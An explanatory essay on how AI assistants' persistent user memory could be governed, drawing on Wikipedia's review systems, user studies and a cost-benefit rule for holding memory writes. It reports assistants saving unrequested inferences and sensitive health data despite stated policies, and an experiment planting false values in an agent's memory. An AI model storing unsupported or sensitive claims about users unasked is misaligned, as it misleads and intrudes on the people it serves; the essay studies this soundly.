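# Earned write access for AI agents to persistent user memory

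## What an assistant records about its user, and who decides

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini keep notes about their users, known as persistent user memory. The assistant uses these notes in later conversations, so someone who has explained her job or diet once does not have to do it again. The assistant writes most of the notes unprompted, and usually nobody checks an entry before it takes effect. Earned write access is one way to govern this memory. The assistant starts with its entries under review, gains the right to save certain kinds of entry without review once its record justifies that, and loses the right if its record worsens.

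A user might ask an assistant to shorten an email and mention that she was up past 2 a.m. for the second night running. The assistant shortens the email and also saves the line "User has insomnia." She never said that, and she may have been up because of a deadline, a new baby, or a cricket series in another time zone. When she asks for a training plan weeks later, the assistant adjusts it for a disorder she may not have.

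### From a remark to a record

The model condenses something in the conversation to a sentence or two, usually in the third person, and the software around the model stores that text under the user's account. When she opens a new conversation, the software adds some or all of the stored text to the prompt, which the model receives along with her question. This process doesn't retrain the model. Users often imagine that memory works differently. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China. Some thought that memory lasted only within one chat window, and another wondered whether the company relabelled old chats and trained the model on them.

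In ChatGPT's original design, the model writes memories during the chat by passing a sentence to a tool named "bio", which saves it. OpenAI's 2026 post *Dreaming* describes the successor, a background process that reviews many past chats and keeps a synthesis of them up to date.

"User has insomnia" and "User is an English teacher" have the same form in a later prompt, but they come from different kinds of source. Anyone deciding whether to store them needs to know the difference. A stated fact records something the user said directly, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", an example from Google's help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. An inference records something the assistant concluded and the user did not say. Imported content comes from a web page, a document, an email or the output of a tool, and a stranger may have written it. An airline's confirmation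 in a connected mailbox can become "User is flying to Lisbon on Friday", even if the seat is for someone else. Nobody can tell these kinds of entry apart later without provenance, the record of which source an entry came from and how the assistant derived it.

If a user mentions marking her pupils' essays on *Macbeth*, "User teaches English" is a fair inference. An unsupported memory, by contrast, is an entry whose full meaning does not follow from the conversations before it. The insomnia entry is unsupported because two late nights support only "was up late twice this week".

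A proposed write may add, change or delete an entry. Changes deserve as much suspicion as additions. OpenAI presents it as an improvement that ChatGPT will revise "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends. That will usually be right, but the user said only that she was going. If she cancelled, the assistant has replaced what she said with a false inference, without any input from her. Deletions are even harder to notice, because if the assistant wrongly removes a nut allergy, there is no entry left for her to see and correct.

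A person or a program can review a proposed write before or after it is saved. If the review comes before saving, the write has no effect until the reviewer approves it. If it comes after, the write takes effect immediately, and the reviewer may correct or remove it later. A provisional write also takes effect immediately, but it is marked as unconfirmed and can expire. An assistant has a write privilege for a given kind of write if it may save that kind without prior review.

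The value of a review depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of bad items the reviewer stops. A reviewer who rubber-stamps, approving everything without examining it, has a catch rate of zero no matter how many items go through the queue. An operator can measure the catch rate by adding audit items to the queue, which are test cases whose right answers the operator already knows.

### What 80 people's memories contained

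The fullest evidence on what a real memory contains comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 80 regular ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, a site for finding paid research participants. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants used their right under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to get a copy of their data from OpenAI, then donated it to the researchers. By tracing every call to the bio tool back to the user's message before it, the researchers recovered 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the participants. The other 15 had none.

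Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the researchers detected a request. ChatGPT made the other 96% unasked. To detect requests, the researchers searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". This search could mistake a question about how to save money for a request, and it would miss "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The terms given in the paper are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search would also miss an Italian's "ricordati" unless the full list had translations. Even if it missed as many requests as it found, the unrequested share would still be 92%.

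The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the GDPR's definitions and had it label each entry. It marked 28% as containing personal data and 7% as falling in the law's special categories, which include health, religion, political opinion and ethnic origin. Health was the most common of these, and 35% of participants had some health information stored. The labels are uncertain, since two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74%. The 28% figure also looks much too low, because the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and the entries are notes about an account holder.

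The 7% is harder for OpenAI to explain, because its documentation said that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive information. Seven percent of 2,050 entries is about 143. Even if all 84 requests the researchers detected had concerned sensitive matters, around 60 sensitive entries would have had no detected request.

Psychological content, meaning any reference to a mental state, appeared in 52% of the entries. Much of this content was not very intimate, since 73% of these entries recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. But the 52% also includes a note on one user's fear of failure in career decisions, and another on a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family.

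Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what the user said, but this figure is an average word overlap. The researchers computed the share of each entry's words that occur somewhere in the user's history, then averaged those shares. The overlap was 47% with the triggering message alone and 63% with the user's messages in the same conversation. It reached 84% only when the comparison text also included memories from earlier conversations, so one entry the assistant wrote could count as support for the next. For example, if "has insomnia" were already on file, "User's insomnia is getting worse" would score well.

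A second, more telling measure is how well each entry followed from the history. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Human annotators agreed with its ratings about 94% of the time on a sample of 50 entries. Nearly a quarter of the entries therefore went beyond what the user had said, or about seven for each user with stored entries.

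A memory entry can be ungrounded and still be true. One user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. The rating model had no access to the file and marked the entry unsupported, though the name was presumably right. Another user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is weakly supported but very probably true. Grounded entries can also be false, since people joke, role-play and move house. Measuring how often assistants save false information is a separate task that requires a known right answer for each entry.

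The researchers' tool, Attribution Shield, works before any memory is created. It suggests a rewording of the user's question, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 queries, GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the rewordings attributed less to the user. The tool keeps sensitive information out of memory, but it also keeps out facts the user might have wanted the assistant to remember, and it doesn't change what the assistant tends to record.

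### The defaults in late 2026

Dash and colleagues studied one product, whose design OpenAI has since begun to replace, so their percentages may not apply to what people use now. But the basic arrangement, in which the assistant writes first and the user can look afterwards, has not changed much.

Anthropic is the most explicit about what its assistant records and who decides. According to *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual accounts, free or paid, and off for Team and Enterprise accounts until an owner turns it on. Claude saves topics during the chat without being asked. It doesn't save health, race, religion, politics or similar subjects unless the user opts in, after which a notice appears each time it saves something about them. It excludes a few kinds of information, including government ID numbers, criminal history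 and immigration status, even if the user asks it to save them.

In effect, Claude may record everyday matters, can be given permission to record sensitive ones, and can never be given permission to record that last group. Any change in permission depends on the user's preference, not on Claude's accuracy. Drawing the line by subject has a drawback, which Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* illustrates with a gluten allergy. The allergy is health information, but a person planning meals would want the assistant to know about it.

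Google turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default, according to its announcements for Canada and Britain (*Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*). In February, 9to5Google (2026) reported that the feature was reaching free users everywhere except Europe. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) describe connecting Gmail, Photos and other Google apps as a separate choice that is off by default. Once a subscriber connects them, every new chat starts with that personalisation on, according to a Google help page.

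Google was late to give users a proper view of what Gemini remembers about them. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported in November that a new page sorts these memories into categories and lets users edit them, delete them and see their change history. Officially the page is for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country.

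ChatGPT has two memory systems side by side, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. The older one keeps a list of separate items, which ChatGPT saves either at the user's request or on its own as useful context. The newer one continually updates a broader summary and, depending on plan and region, can draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. The only memory default the page gives is that the newer system is off in healthcare and regulated workspaces. Users can correct the summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details, including some from sources that it does not display individually, so a user who reads all of it may not see everything ChatGPT remembers.

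None of the three companies' help pages describes asking the user to approve an everyday memory before it takes effect, although coding agents commonly ask for approval before they run a command.

### What users say they want to control

People in interviews ask for more than this. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants wanted to "manually control what is added and what is not", and another wanted to decide after seeing the proposed entry. Others wanted to know which old memory an update had replaced. They spoke more sharply about inferences. One compared the experience to "running naked", and another asked to see what the system had inferred and to be able to delete it.

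Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed keeping each new entry "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects it. The system would also treat its own significant conclusions as hypotheses for the user to confirm. They warned that more control brings more mental load and fatigue. One participant they interviewed had switched memory on and "never opened the management interface", a hint that some users might not use the added control.

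In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) spoke to 14 users of AI companions, chatbots that people talk to for company or role-play. They questioned eight of them closely about memory. One wanted the companion to ask before each use of a memory, while several cared more about inspecting, correcting or deleting what it kept. No one argued against being asked, but Guo and colleagues sensibly don't take this to mean that users want constant confirmation.

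Several of the complaints resemble the insomnia case. A companion treated one user as "introverted" everywhere, though she was sometimes outgoing. Another user, two days after a low mood, was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" A third said that if the companion had to remember a passing mood at all, "one week is enough", which is close to asking for a provisional write. Guo and colleagues included the principle that "one bad night does not define a personality" in their instructions for companions.

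They also distinguish three permissions: to keep a piece of information, to use it, and to mention it. Write access covers only keeping it, so the assistant can still mention an entry at a bad moment, even one the user gladly approved.

These interviews are good evidence that inferences bother people in a way that stated facts do not, but poor evidence about how much reviewing anyone would do. Both samples are small, and Zhang and colleagues' participants were all between 19 and 27. Wishing for control in an interview also takes much less effort than reading forty confirmations a week.

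### Where the comparison with shared knowledge bases holds

ChatGPT has had memory only since April 2024, so there has been little time to learn how review works in practice. Shared knowledge bases have a much longer record. Wikipedia, Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, the open music database MusicBrainz and Google Map Maker, which let the public edit Google's maps, all accepted contributors whose quality nobody knew in advance. Their operators had to decide whether to check a contribution before or after it appeared, which contributions to check, when to trust a contributor with more, and what to do when that trust proved misplaced. Designers of assistant memory face the same decisions.

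The comparison with Wikipedia fails mainly because of who reviews the changes. Many volunteers can see a doubtful edit on Wikipedia, so one may catch what another misses. A user's memory usually has only one reviewer, the user. Neither the volunteers nor the user are paid, but the volunteers came to work on an encyclopedia, while the user came for help with a task such as shortening an email.

The user who reviews the record is also its subject. She knows whether she has insomnia better than any encyclopedist could, and she doesn't need a published source to confirm it. But she may delete a true entry because it is unwelcome, or keep one because it flatters her, and no second reader can object.

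The writers also differ. Each Wikipedia editor has their own history, whereas one assistant makes nearly all the writes to a user's memory. When the company replaces the underlying model, a different writer takes over under the same name. Experience with the knowledge bases is therefore a better guide to handling writers than to how much checking one person will tolerate.

### Forty writes a week

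The amount of checking depends on how many writes an assistant proposes. In a hypothetical case, an assistant proposes 40 writes a week to one user's memory: 24 stated facts, 12 inferences and 4 pieces of imported content.

That is a high rate compared with Dash and colleagues' participants. Those with a memory had about 32 entries each after at least 90 days of use, or at most two or three a week on average. Forty a week would be plausible for an assistant that works through the day and has access to its user's mail. The assumed share of inferences, 30%, is also above the 23% of entries that GPT-4o rated as going beyond the user's words, and Dash and colleagues did not count imported content separately. A lighter user would have fewer entries, and the mix may well be different.

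## Review before saving or after: what Wikipedia's experience shows

If all 40 of those writes had to wait for approval, no false entry about insomnia could spoil the user's training plan. But the assistant also couldn't use the 24 things she had told it herself until somebody approved them. Wikipedia's volunteers have faced the same trade-off for well over a decade. Edits to most Wikipedia articles are reviewed after saving. They appear at once, and other volunteers correct or remove them later if they object. Some language editions hold certain edits until a volunteer has approved them. Each edition sets its own rules, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts them all, publishes their edit histories, so researchers can see what changed when an edition began to hold edits.

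### How an edit waits for approval

The software that holds the edits, Flagged Revisions, came from the Foundation and its German chapter. An edition that uses it divides contributors into trusted and untrusted. People who edit without an account always count as untrusted. New accounts start as untrusted and gain trust automatically when they pass a threshold, which on German Wikipedia includes 300 edits.

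Suppose someone without an account changes a footballer's year of birth from 1994 to 1949. The software adds the edit to a queue of pending changes, and readers continue to see 1994, as in the last version a reviewer approved. A volunteer with reviewing rights can then approve the edit, correct it and publish the corrected version, or revert the article to an earlier version. The software doesn't notify the contributor of the reviewer's decision. If a trusted user had made the same change, readers would have seen 1949 immediately.

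Some Wikipedia editions show every edit immediately and use Flagged Revisions only to track which edits somebody has checked, according to a project description on the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Outreachy 31*). Finnish and Ukrainian Wikipedia work this way, while English Wikipedia holds edits for review only on selected pages (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Understanding the usage and impact of the Flagged Revisions extension*).

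### What happened to the errors

The broadest test of holding edits for review is *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022). It covers 17 language editions, from German and Russian to Esperanto and Interlingua, over the 12 months before and the 12 months after each one turned on Flagged Revisions. The researchers used an interrupted time series, fitting one trend to the monthly figures before the switch and another to those after it, then testing whether the level or slope changed at that point. They had no comparison group of editions that never switched, so anything else that changed on an edition at the same time would look like an effect of the software. The editions switched on different dates, though, so a single outside event is less likely to explain a change across editions.

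Some editions receive thousands of edits a year and others millions. To give each equal weight, Tran and colleagues converted every figure into standard deviations, a measure of how much that edition's own figure varied over the two years. They counted an edit as bad if somebody later reverted it. The number of bad edits that readers could see fell by 1.78 standard deviations among unregistered users and by 1.76 among people making their first edit from a new account. Among returning account holders, many of whom were already trusted, it fell by 0.35, which could have been chance.

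Tran and colleagues call this "an unambiguous and unmitigated success", but much of it follows from how the software works. An edit is counted only if readers could see it and somebody reverted it. Flagged Revisions hides pending edits from readers, so an edit that a reviewer reverts while it is pending isn't counted, whatever its quality. Still, the reviewers must have examined at least some of the edits they approved. If they had approved everything without checking, the bad edits would have become public and other volunteers would have reverted them later, as they did before. The share of bad edits that reviewers caught is unknown, because a bad edit that a reviewer approved and nobody noticed afterwards is never counted.

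It is also impossible to work out from 1.78 standard deviations how many bad edits the reviewers stopped. If an edition had exactly 100 visible bad edits every month for a year, then exactly 90 every month for the next, the mean over the two years would be 95 and the standard deviation would be 5, so the drop of 10 would equal 2 standard deviations. If the number had instead fallen from 100 to zero, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 50, and the drop would again equal 2 standard deviations. A figure close to 2 means that the number of visible bad edits changed abruptly and stayed changed, but the change could be almost any size.

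### What happened to the contributors

Tran and colleagues found no clear evidence that holding edits for review led people to make better ones. They were testing the legal scholar James Grimmelmann's idea that people whose work goes through moderation would "learn to check themselves". If so, the revert rate, the share of edits that somebody eventually reverts, should have fallen. It changed by less than 0.1 standard deviations among unregistered users and rose by about 0.1 among first-time account holders, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. According to their simulations, the researchers had at least an 80% chance of detecting a sudden change of 0.4 standard deviations, so they could have missed a modest improvement but probably not a large one.

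This is a weak test of Grimmelmann's idea because the software never told contributors whether a reviewer had accepted their work, which left them little to learn from. It is a better test of holding contributions without feedback, in which case people seem to keep making the same mistakes.

Unregistered users did edit less, with monthly edits falling by 0.63 standard deviations, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this drop is statistically significant. Because they ran many tests, Tran and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by eight, to 0.00625. They write that the drop does not pass this stricter threshold, but their table gives a p-value of 0.003, which does. If the table is right, this drop is the best-supported harm in the paper, and their conclusion that fears of harm "may be overstated" needs an exception for people without accounts.

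Because the revert rate did not change, the fall suggests that these editions lost good and bad edits in roughly equal proportion. If Flagged Revisions had mainly put off vandals, the revert rate among the editors who stayed should have gone down.

To measure the effect on newcomers, Tran and colleagues followed 1,972,861 people who first edited in the 90 days before or after the switch. They counted a newcomer as having returned if that person began another editing session within 60 days (one passage in the paper has "620", a slip). They admit that this definition is generous, since an hour's pause is enough to start a new session, so someone who edits twice in one day can count as having returned.

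The highlighted figure concerns newcomers with accounts whose first session never went public. Before the switch, 67% of them returned. Afterwards the rate was about 2% lower, which is about one percentage point based on the model's coefficients. The p-value of 0.031 also fails to meet the stricter threshold, despite a sample of almost two million. For newcomers with accounts whose first session did go public, the model estimates practically no change.

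The Foundation had feared a worse effect. Its staff had long supposed that holding edits slowed the growth in new editors, and it stopped installing Flagged Revisions on further wikis. A staff member later wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that, as far as they could tell, nobody had justified this belief with solid data. The Foundation then commissioned a study, which finished in 2025, but the researchers interviewed only six experienced editors and no newcomers. Tran and colleagues' estimate is therefore still the better evidence on whether holding edits slows the growth in new editors.

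### Two hours or thirteen days

The averages for the 17 editions combine some where edits waited an hour or two with others where they waited weeks. When Tran and colleagues wrote, German Wikipedia had 19,994 users with reviewing rights, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days.

German Wikipedia therefore had about eight times as many reviewers and a wait more than 150 times shorter. Waits don't shrink in proportion to the number of reviewers, because they depend on whether reviewers keep up with new edits. If reviewers fall even slightly behind, the queue keeps growing and each edit waits longer than the last.

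The Russian figure may be out of date. According to a bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator, the software had stopped updating the published waiting times on wikis with Flagged Revisions. Hungarian Wikipedia's page, for instance, looked current but showed a median from December 2014.

The German figure has since changed. German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024) lists 22,025 reviewers and a median wait of just under half an hour. The average was almost 27 hours because a minority of edits waited much longer, with one in twenty taking more than three and a half days. Volunteers had told one another that German reviewers settle nearly all pending edits within a day. By these figures, the share was between 90% and 95%. That is impressive for unpaid work, but even the best-staffed edition leaves some edits waiting because nobody is keen to judge them.

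Flagged Revisions "tends to generate a huge backlog", according to the Wikimedia Phabricator project description, and smaller editions have looked elsewhere for help. On Finnish Wikipedia, a bot now approves routine edits, such as those that restore an already approved version.

### Good drafts that nobody finished

English Wikipedia has more experience with holding whole articles for review. In its Articles for Creation process, a newcomer writes a draft in a separate area and submits it, and an experienced volunteer accepts or declines it. An accepted draft moves into the encyclopedia. If the volunteer declines the draft, the newcomer gets a reason and can revise and resubmit it.

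*Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014) argues that the Articles for Creation process made newcomers less productive. The paper counts an article as a success if it was still in the encyclopedia 30 days after publication. The number of successful articles per newcomer who created a page dropped sharply in February 2011, around the time newcomers began to use the process heavily.

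The timing weakens their argument. They report that the steep rise in drafts began only in mid-2011, so something else may have started the decline. Their evidence on how drafts fail is more useful than their evidence on how many articles Wikipedia lost because of the process.

Schneider and colleagues rejected review delays as the explanation for the fall in successful articles. Earlier that year, Wikimedia's researchers had reported the same fall and attributed it, "presumably", to the backlog of reviews, according to a summary passed on by infoDOCKET (2014), a news site for librarians. But Schneider and colleagues found that 65.5% of drafts got a first review within 24 hours of submission and only 11% waited more than a week. A bigger loss came before review, as 29.4% of newcomers' drafts that were at least a year old had never reached a reviewer. Many newcomers apparently didn't realise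 that they had to submit their drafts.

Drafts also got less help from other people. Readers who come across a rough article in the encyclopedia may fix a date or add a source, but drafts were harder to find because Google didn't index them and, by policy, the encyclopedia's articles didn't link to them. In each of their first four weeks, articles started in the encyclopedia had more contributors besides their creator than drafts did, and more revisions by those contributors. Some of that gap may reflect the subjects people chose to draft, which the comparison doesn't adjust for. In the first week, other people changed more bytes of text on drafts than on articles, but after that they changed more on articles.

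One draft biography entered the review process in February 2011 and was reviewed 11 hours later. The reviewer proposed deleting it, and another reviewer withdrew the proposal within minutes, presumably because the subject deserved an article. More than three years later, the draft was still unpublished. Its creator wrote three versions of the biography between 2010 and 2012, and this was the second. The reviewers of these drafts mostly noted their faults and moved on, because their job was to sort articles, not write them.

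Reviewers also had an incentive to decline articles. Other volunteers criticised reviewers who accepted a poor article, sometimes harshly and in public, whereas wrongly declining one usually annoyed only its author. One reviewer declined a medical article for inadequate references although it cited medical journals correctly. The author asked Wikipedia's medicine group for a different reviewer, who accepted it within an hour without changing the references. An article on an Emmy-winning television programme from the 1980s was rejected twice and took 15 months to be accepted.

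None of this would appear in a check of the accepted articles. According to the summary on infoDOCKET, articles that had begun as drafts survived almost 100% of the time. An operator who judged memory review only by the accuracy of approved entries could get an equally high figure even if the reviewer rejected half of the true entries.

### Moving the work to another queue

Between September 2017 and March 2018, English Wikipedia sent many more newcomers down this route. Only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits could create an article directly, and the site steered everyone else towards a draft. Volunteers had voted for such a trial in 2011, in a discussion with more than 500 participants, but the Foundation had refused to run it (Kudpung, 2018, *ACTRIAL wrap-up*). This time the Foundation agreed and hired an analyst to measure the effects.

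*Post-trial Research Report* (Warncke-Wang, 2018), the analyst's own account, compares the trial's first two months with earlier years and finds no change in how many newcomers registered or how much they edited. Of all new accounts, 3.3% were still editing in their fifth week, compared with 2.8% in the same months of 2014 to 2016, though Warncke-Wang doubted that the trial caused the increase. Among newcomers who wrote drafts, 4.6% came back, compared with 5.2% in earlier years, but this group now included people who would otherwise have created articles directly. The difference disappeared once he accounted for this.

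Volunteers also had to delete fewer new articles as spam, copying or nonsense. The quality of the remaining new articles didn't change. As with Flagged Revisions, the restriction filtered what readers saw but had no visible effect on how well people wrote.

Much of the reviewing passed to a different group of volunteers. New submissions to Articles for Creation averaged 137 a day, compared with a forecast of 53.9 based on previous years, according to the Foundation's research page, *Research:Autoconfirmed article creation trial*. The queue of drafts grew, although it had shrunk in the same months of 2015 and 2016. The patrollers who check new articles after publication had less to do. They began the trial with more than 14,000 articles waiting and cut that number considerably, but mainly through a special effort in December and January. Only about 1.2% of the pages created in the draft area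 reached the encyclopedia.

The volunteers liked the result anyway. Kudpung, a supporter of the restriction, reported in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, that patrollers soon noticed many more unsuitable pages and a growing backlog when the trial ended. The Signpost (2018) also covered objections to making the restriction permanent, including those of an administrator who had deleted over 3,500 pages and worried about the load on draft reviewers. Her side lost, and the request to the Foundation, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Permanently implement autoconfirmed-account-requirement for new article creation on en.wiki* (2018), set 3 May as the latest date for the change.

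### Why holding cost more in one place than another

Tran and colleagues found that holding edits for review did little harm, while Schneider and colleagues found that holding articles did a good deal of harm. The findings are compatible because the two groups studied different kinds of waiting.

A pending edit under Flagged Revisions is usually a small change to an article that stays online. The edit joins the queue automatically, so its author can't forget to submit it. By default the software hides it only from readers without accounts, and registered editors can keep improving the page. A draft is a whole article, and readers have nothing on the subject until a reviewer accepts it. Its author must know to submit it and usually has to fix its faults alone. A draft also takes longer to judge, because deciding whether a South African band deserves an article takes some reading, while anyone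 can spot that a 1949 birth date is wrong for a current footballer.

The researchers also measured different things. Tran and colleagues counted edits and returning newcomers, while Schneider and colleagues counted articles that lasted. A newcomer who spends a month failing to publish one article might make plenty of edits and return many times, so she would look successful in the first study but not in the second.

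### Holding an assistant's writes

Holding entries for review would protect a user's memory from errors, as it protects Wikipedia's readers. While an entry such as "User has insomnia" waits in the queue, the assistant can't use it to adjust a training plan. As on Wikipedia, the protection ends when a reviewer approves the entry, so it depends on the reviewer actually examining it.

There is no reason to expect the assistant to learn from waiting for review. Rejecting an entry doesn't change the model that wrote it, so the assistant will propose the same sort of entry next week. A developer could change that by adding past rejections to the assistant's instructions or by training the model on them, which would be more feedback than Flagged Revisions gave its contributors. But the developer would have to build this separately, and until then the user should expect to keep rejecting entries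 like the one about insomnia.

The drawback of reviewing before saving depends heavily on how quickly someone reviews. If each of the 40 weekly writes waited two hours, the German median, the queue would hold about half an entry on average, and the user would hardly notice. If each waited 13 days, as on Russian Wikipedia, about 74 entries would be waiting, including some 45 things she had said herself. German Wikipedia has some 22,000 people to keep its wait short, while the user is the only reviewer of her memory and has other things to do. If she never opens the settings page, like one of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed, her entries will go unreviewed, as did the drafts that nobody submitted.

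Designers should also count the work a rule adds when they estimate how much it saves. At present, a user who cares what the assistant remembers can tidy its memory when she likes. Asking her to approve each entry before it is saved would leave her less to tidy, much as the trial left less for Wikipedia's patrollers to do. But it would also give her a new queue to review, and the assistant would not remember the entries in it until she approved them.

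Wikipedians mainly feared that contributors would give up if their edits had to wait for review. An assistant won't get discouraged and quit, so the fall in unregistered users' edits and the slightly lower return rate are poor reasons to let it save without review. The user, who does the reviewing and also needs the records, may give up instead.

When an addition is held for review, the assistant has to do without the information until the user approves it, which may be too late. "User is flying to Lisbon on Friday" is no help if she approves it the following week. Holding a change is often worse, because the assistant keeps using the old entry. Wikipedia readers can usually manage with the last approved version of an article, which may lack only a sentence or two. But if a user tells her assistant that she has moved from Leeds to Bristol, the last approved entry still says Leeds, and the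 assistant will keep recommending restaurants there. Similarly, if she asks it to forget something and the deletion is held, it will keep using that information.

Entries held for review also can't be corrected through use, much as Wikipedia drafts weren't corrected by passing readers. Suppose the assistant saves the insomnia entry at once and later tells the user that it has kept her training light because she sleeps badly. She can reply that she was only up watching the cricket. If the assistant lightens the plan without explaining why, she won't know there is anything to correct, and the entry stays. Review after saving therefore works better when the assistant mentions what it is relying on, though some users of AI companions found such mentions intrusive when they concerned their mood.

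For most stated facts, waiting for the user's approval before saving has very little benefit. The user already knows whether she is allergic to sesame, and the most likely mistake is that the assistant misheard her. If she mentions the allergy on Monday and the entry is still awaiting her approval on Thursday, the assistant could give her a recipe with tahini in it.

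## Choosing which writes to hold for review

The sesame allergy is an easy case because the user stated it herself, but inferences are harder. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant show the user each new inference with the messages behind it, and let her accept or reject it before the assistant uses it. The paper acknowledges that this takes effort and calls the right balance "a design question rather than a finding".

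### The case for reviewing every inference

Often only the user knows whether an inference about them is true. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history, and 18 regular users rated 215 of its inferences about themselves. They rated 77% as accurate and 16% as inaccurate, and were neutral about the rest. Some of the errors came from text that wasn't about the user. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail of the job as a fact about the participant. Another had brainstormed for a course on acting for business, and the tool inferred an interest in acting.

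A program can catch some errors without asking the user. For example, it can tell from the conversation that two late nights don't amount to insomnia. But the text can also support an inference that is wrong, such as when someone else has been using her account, and then the user may be the only one who can tell.

A false entry can also cause harm without anyone noticing. In the *MemDoctor* (2026) experiment, 80% of the false values planted in an AI agent's memory were still there at the end of the dialogue. The false values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the false record. Deleting the first error may not be enough, since later entries built on it can remain (*More Memory, Worse Agents*, 2026).

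Access to other evidence can also limit the damage from false values. In the *MemDoctor* experiment, false values raised the failure rate by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or saved images supported the right answer. Keeping the original conversation available to the assistant might therefore prevent much of the damage.

Holding writes also causes unseen errors, because the assistant keeps using old entries while the new ones wait for review. In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) tested memory systems on 516 questions about facts that change over time. The pass rate was 76% when the retrieved entries were current and 6% when stale ones were among them. They designed the questions to make staleness matter, so the effect is probably smaller in everyday use.

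Some inferences are unwelcome even when they are right. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated 15 of the 215 inferences as accurate but uncomfortable. One participant felt that an inference about legal records and gender identity was "a little bit of a violation". The least comfortable inferences were both intrusive and surprising, and averaged 1.7 out of 5 for comfort.

Most inferences bothered people much less than that. Average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and participants reported more curiosity than distress. In another study, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), people were slightly more comfortable with accurate inferences than with inaccurate ones. Review is also a poor remedy for intrusiveness, because it shows the user the inference. When one of Monteiro and colleagues' participants read that she might be socially isolated, she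 said "Oh, my God, it knows," and a request to approve that entry would have startled her just as much.

### The case against

Every review takes some of the user's attention. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention agents' questions took in customer-service tasks, using eight language models and simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question counted as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it. Capping the agents at one to three questions per task reduced the attention used by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they had earned with unlimited questions.

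A few questions therefore produced most of the benefit, which supports asking selectively. When the agents also checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the demand on the user's attention fell by another 13% with little loss of score. However, the simulated users couldn't get tired, and the tasks ended too soon to show the trouble a wrong assumption could cause a month later. The experiment may therefore understate both the burden of asking and the harm of not asking.

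An agent can also search for the answer before it asks the user. In the mathematical model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best number of failed searches before asking rises with the penalty for asking, from one search at a penalty of 3 to six at a penalty of 60. For example, an assistant that suspects its user sleeps badly could look through her other conversations before asking her.

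Holding a correct inference also keeps the assistant from using it in the meantime, but a provisional write avoids that.

The most serious objection to review is fatigue. Someone who has to approve 40 entries a week may stop reading them, and then review still takes up their time but no longer catches bad entries. The obvious solution is to send them fewer entries, chosen by how much harm each could do.

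### A rule for deciding

An operator should hold a proposed write when

r · p · H > c + (1 − p) · q · B

The terms are:

- r, the catch rate, or the share of bad writes that the reviewer stops
- p, the chance that the write is wrong
- H, the harm if a wrong write stands
- c, the cost of one review
- q, the chance that a correct write is refused or arrives too late to be useful
- B, the value of a correct write

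Saving without review has an expected loss of p·H. Holding has an expected loss of c for the review, plus p·(1 − r)·H for errors the reviewer misses, plus (1 − p)·q·B for correct writes that are lost or late. The rule is to hold a write when holding has the smaller expected loss. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same principle from decision theory to agents' questions, so that an agent asks only when the expected gain exceeds the burden of asking.

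This example uses invented but plausible values, measured in minutes of the user's time. The entry "User has insomnia" has a 20% chance of being wrong (p = 0.2), and if wrong it would waste 50 minutes, mostly on a training plan that doesn't suit her. A review takes her half a minute and catches 80% of errors. A correct entry is worth 5 minutes, but holding it creates a 5% chance that it is refused or late. Holding the entry therefore saves her an expected 0.8 × 0.2 × 50 = 8.0 minutes and loses her 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.7 minutes, so the operator should hold it.

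For a stated fact such as "User doesn't own a car", the chance of error might be 2%, and an error might cause 10 minutes of harm. Holding the write for review would then prevent an average of 0.16 minutes of harm but lose 0.745 minutes, so the assistant should save the fact without review.

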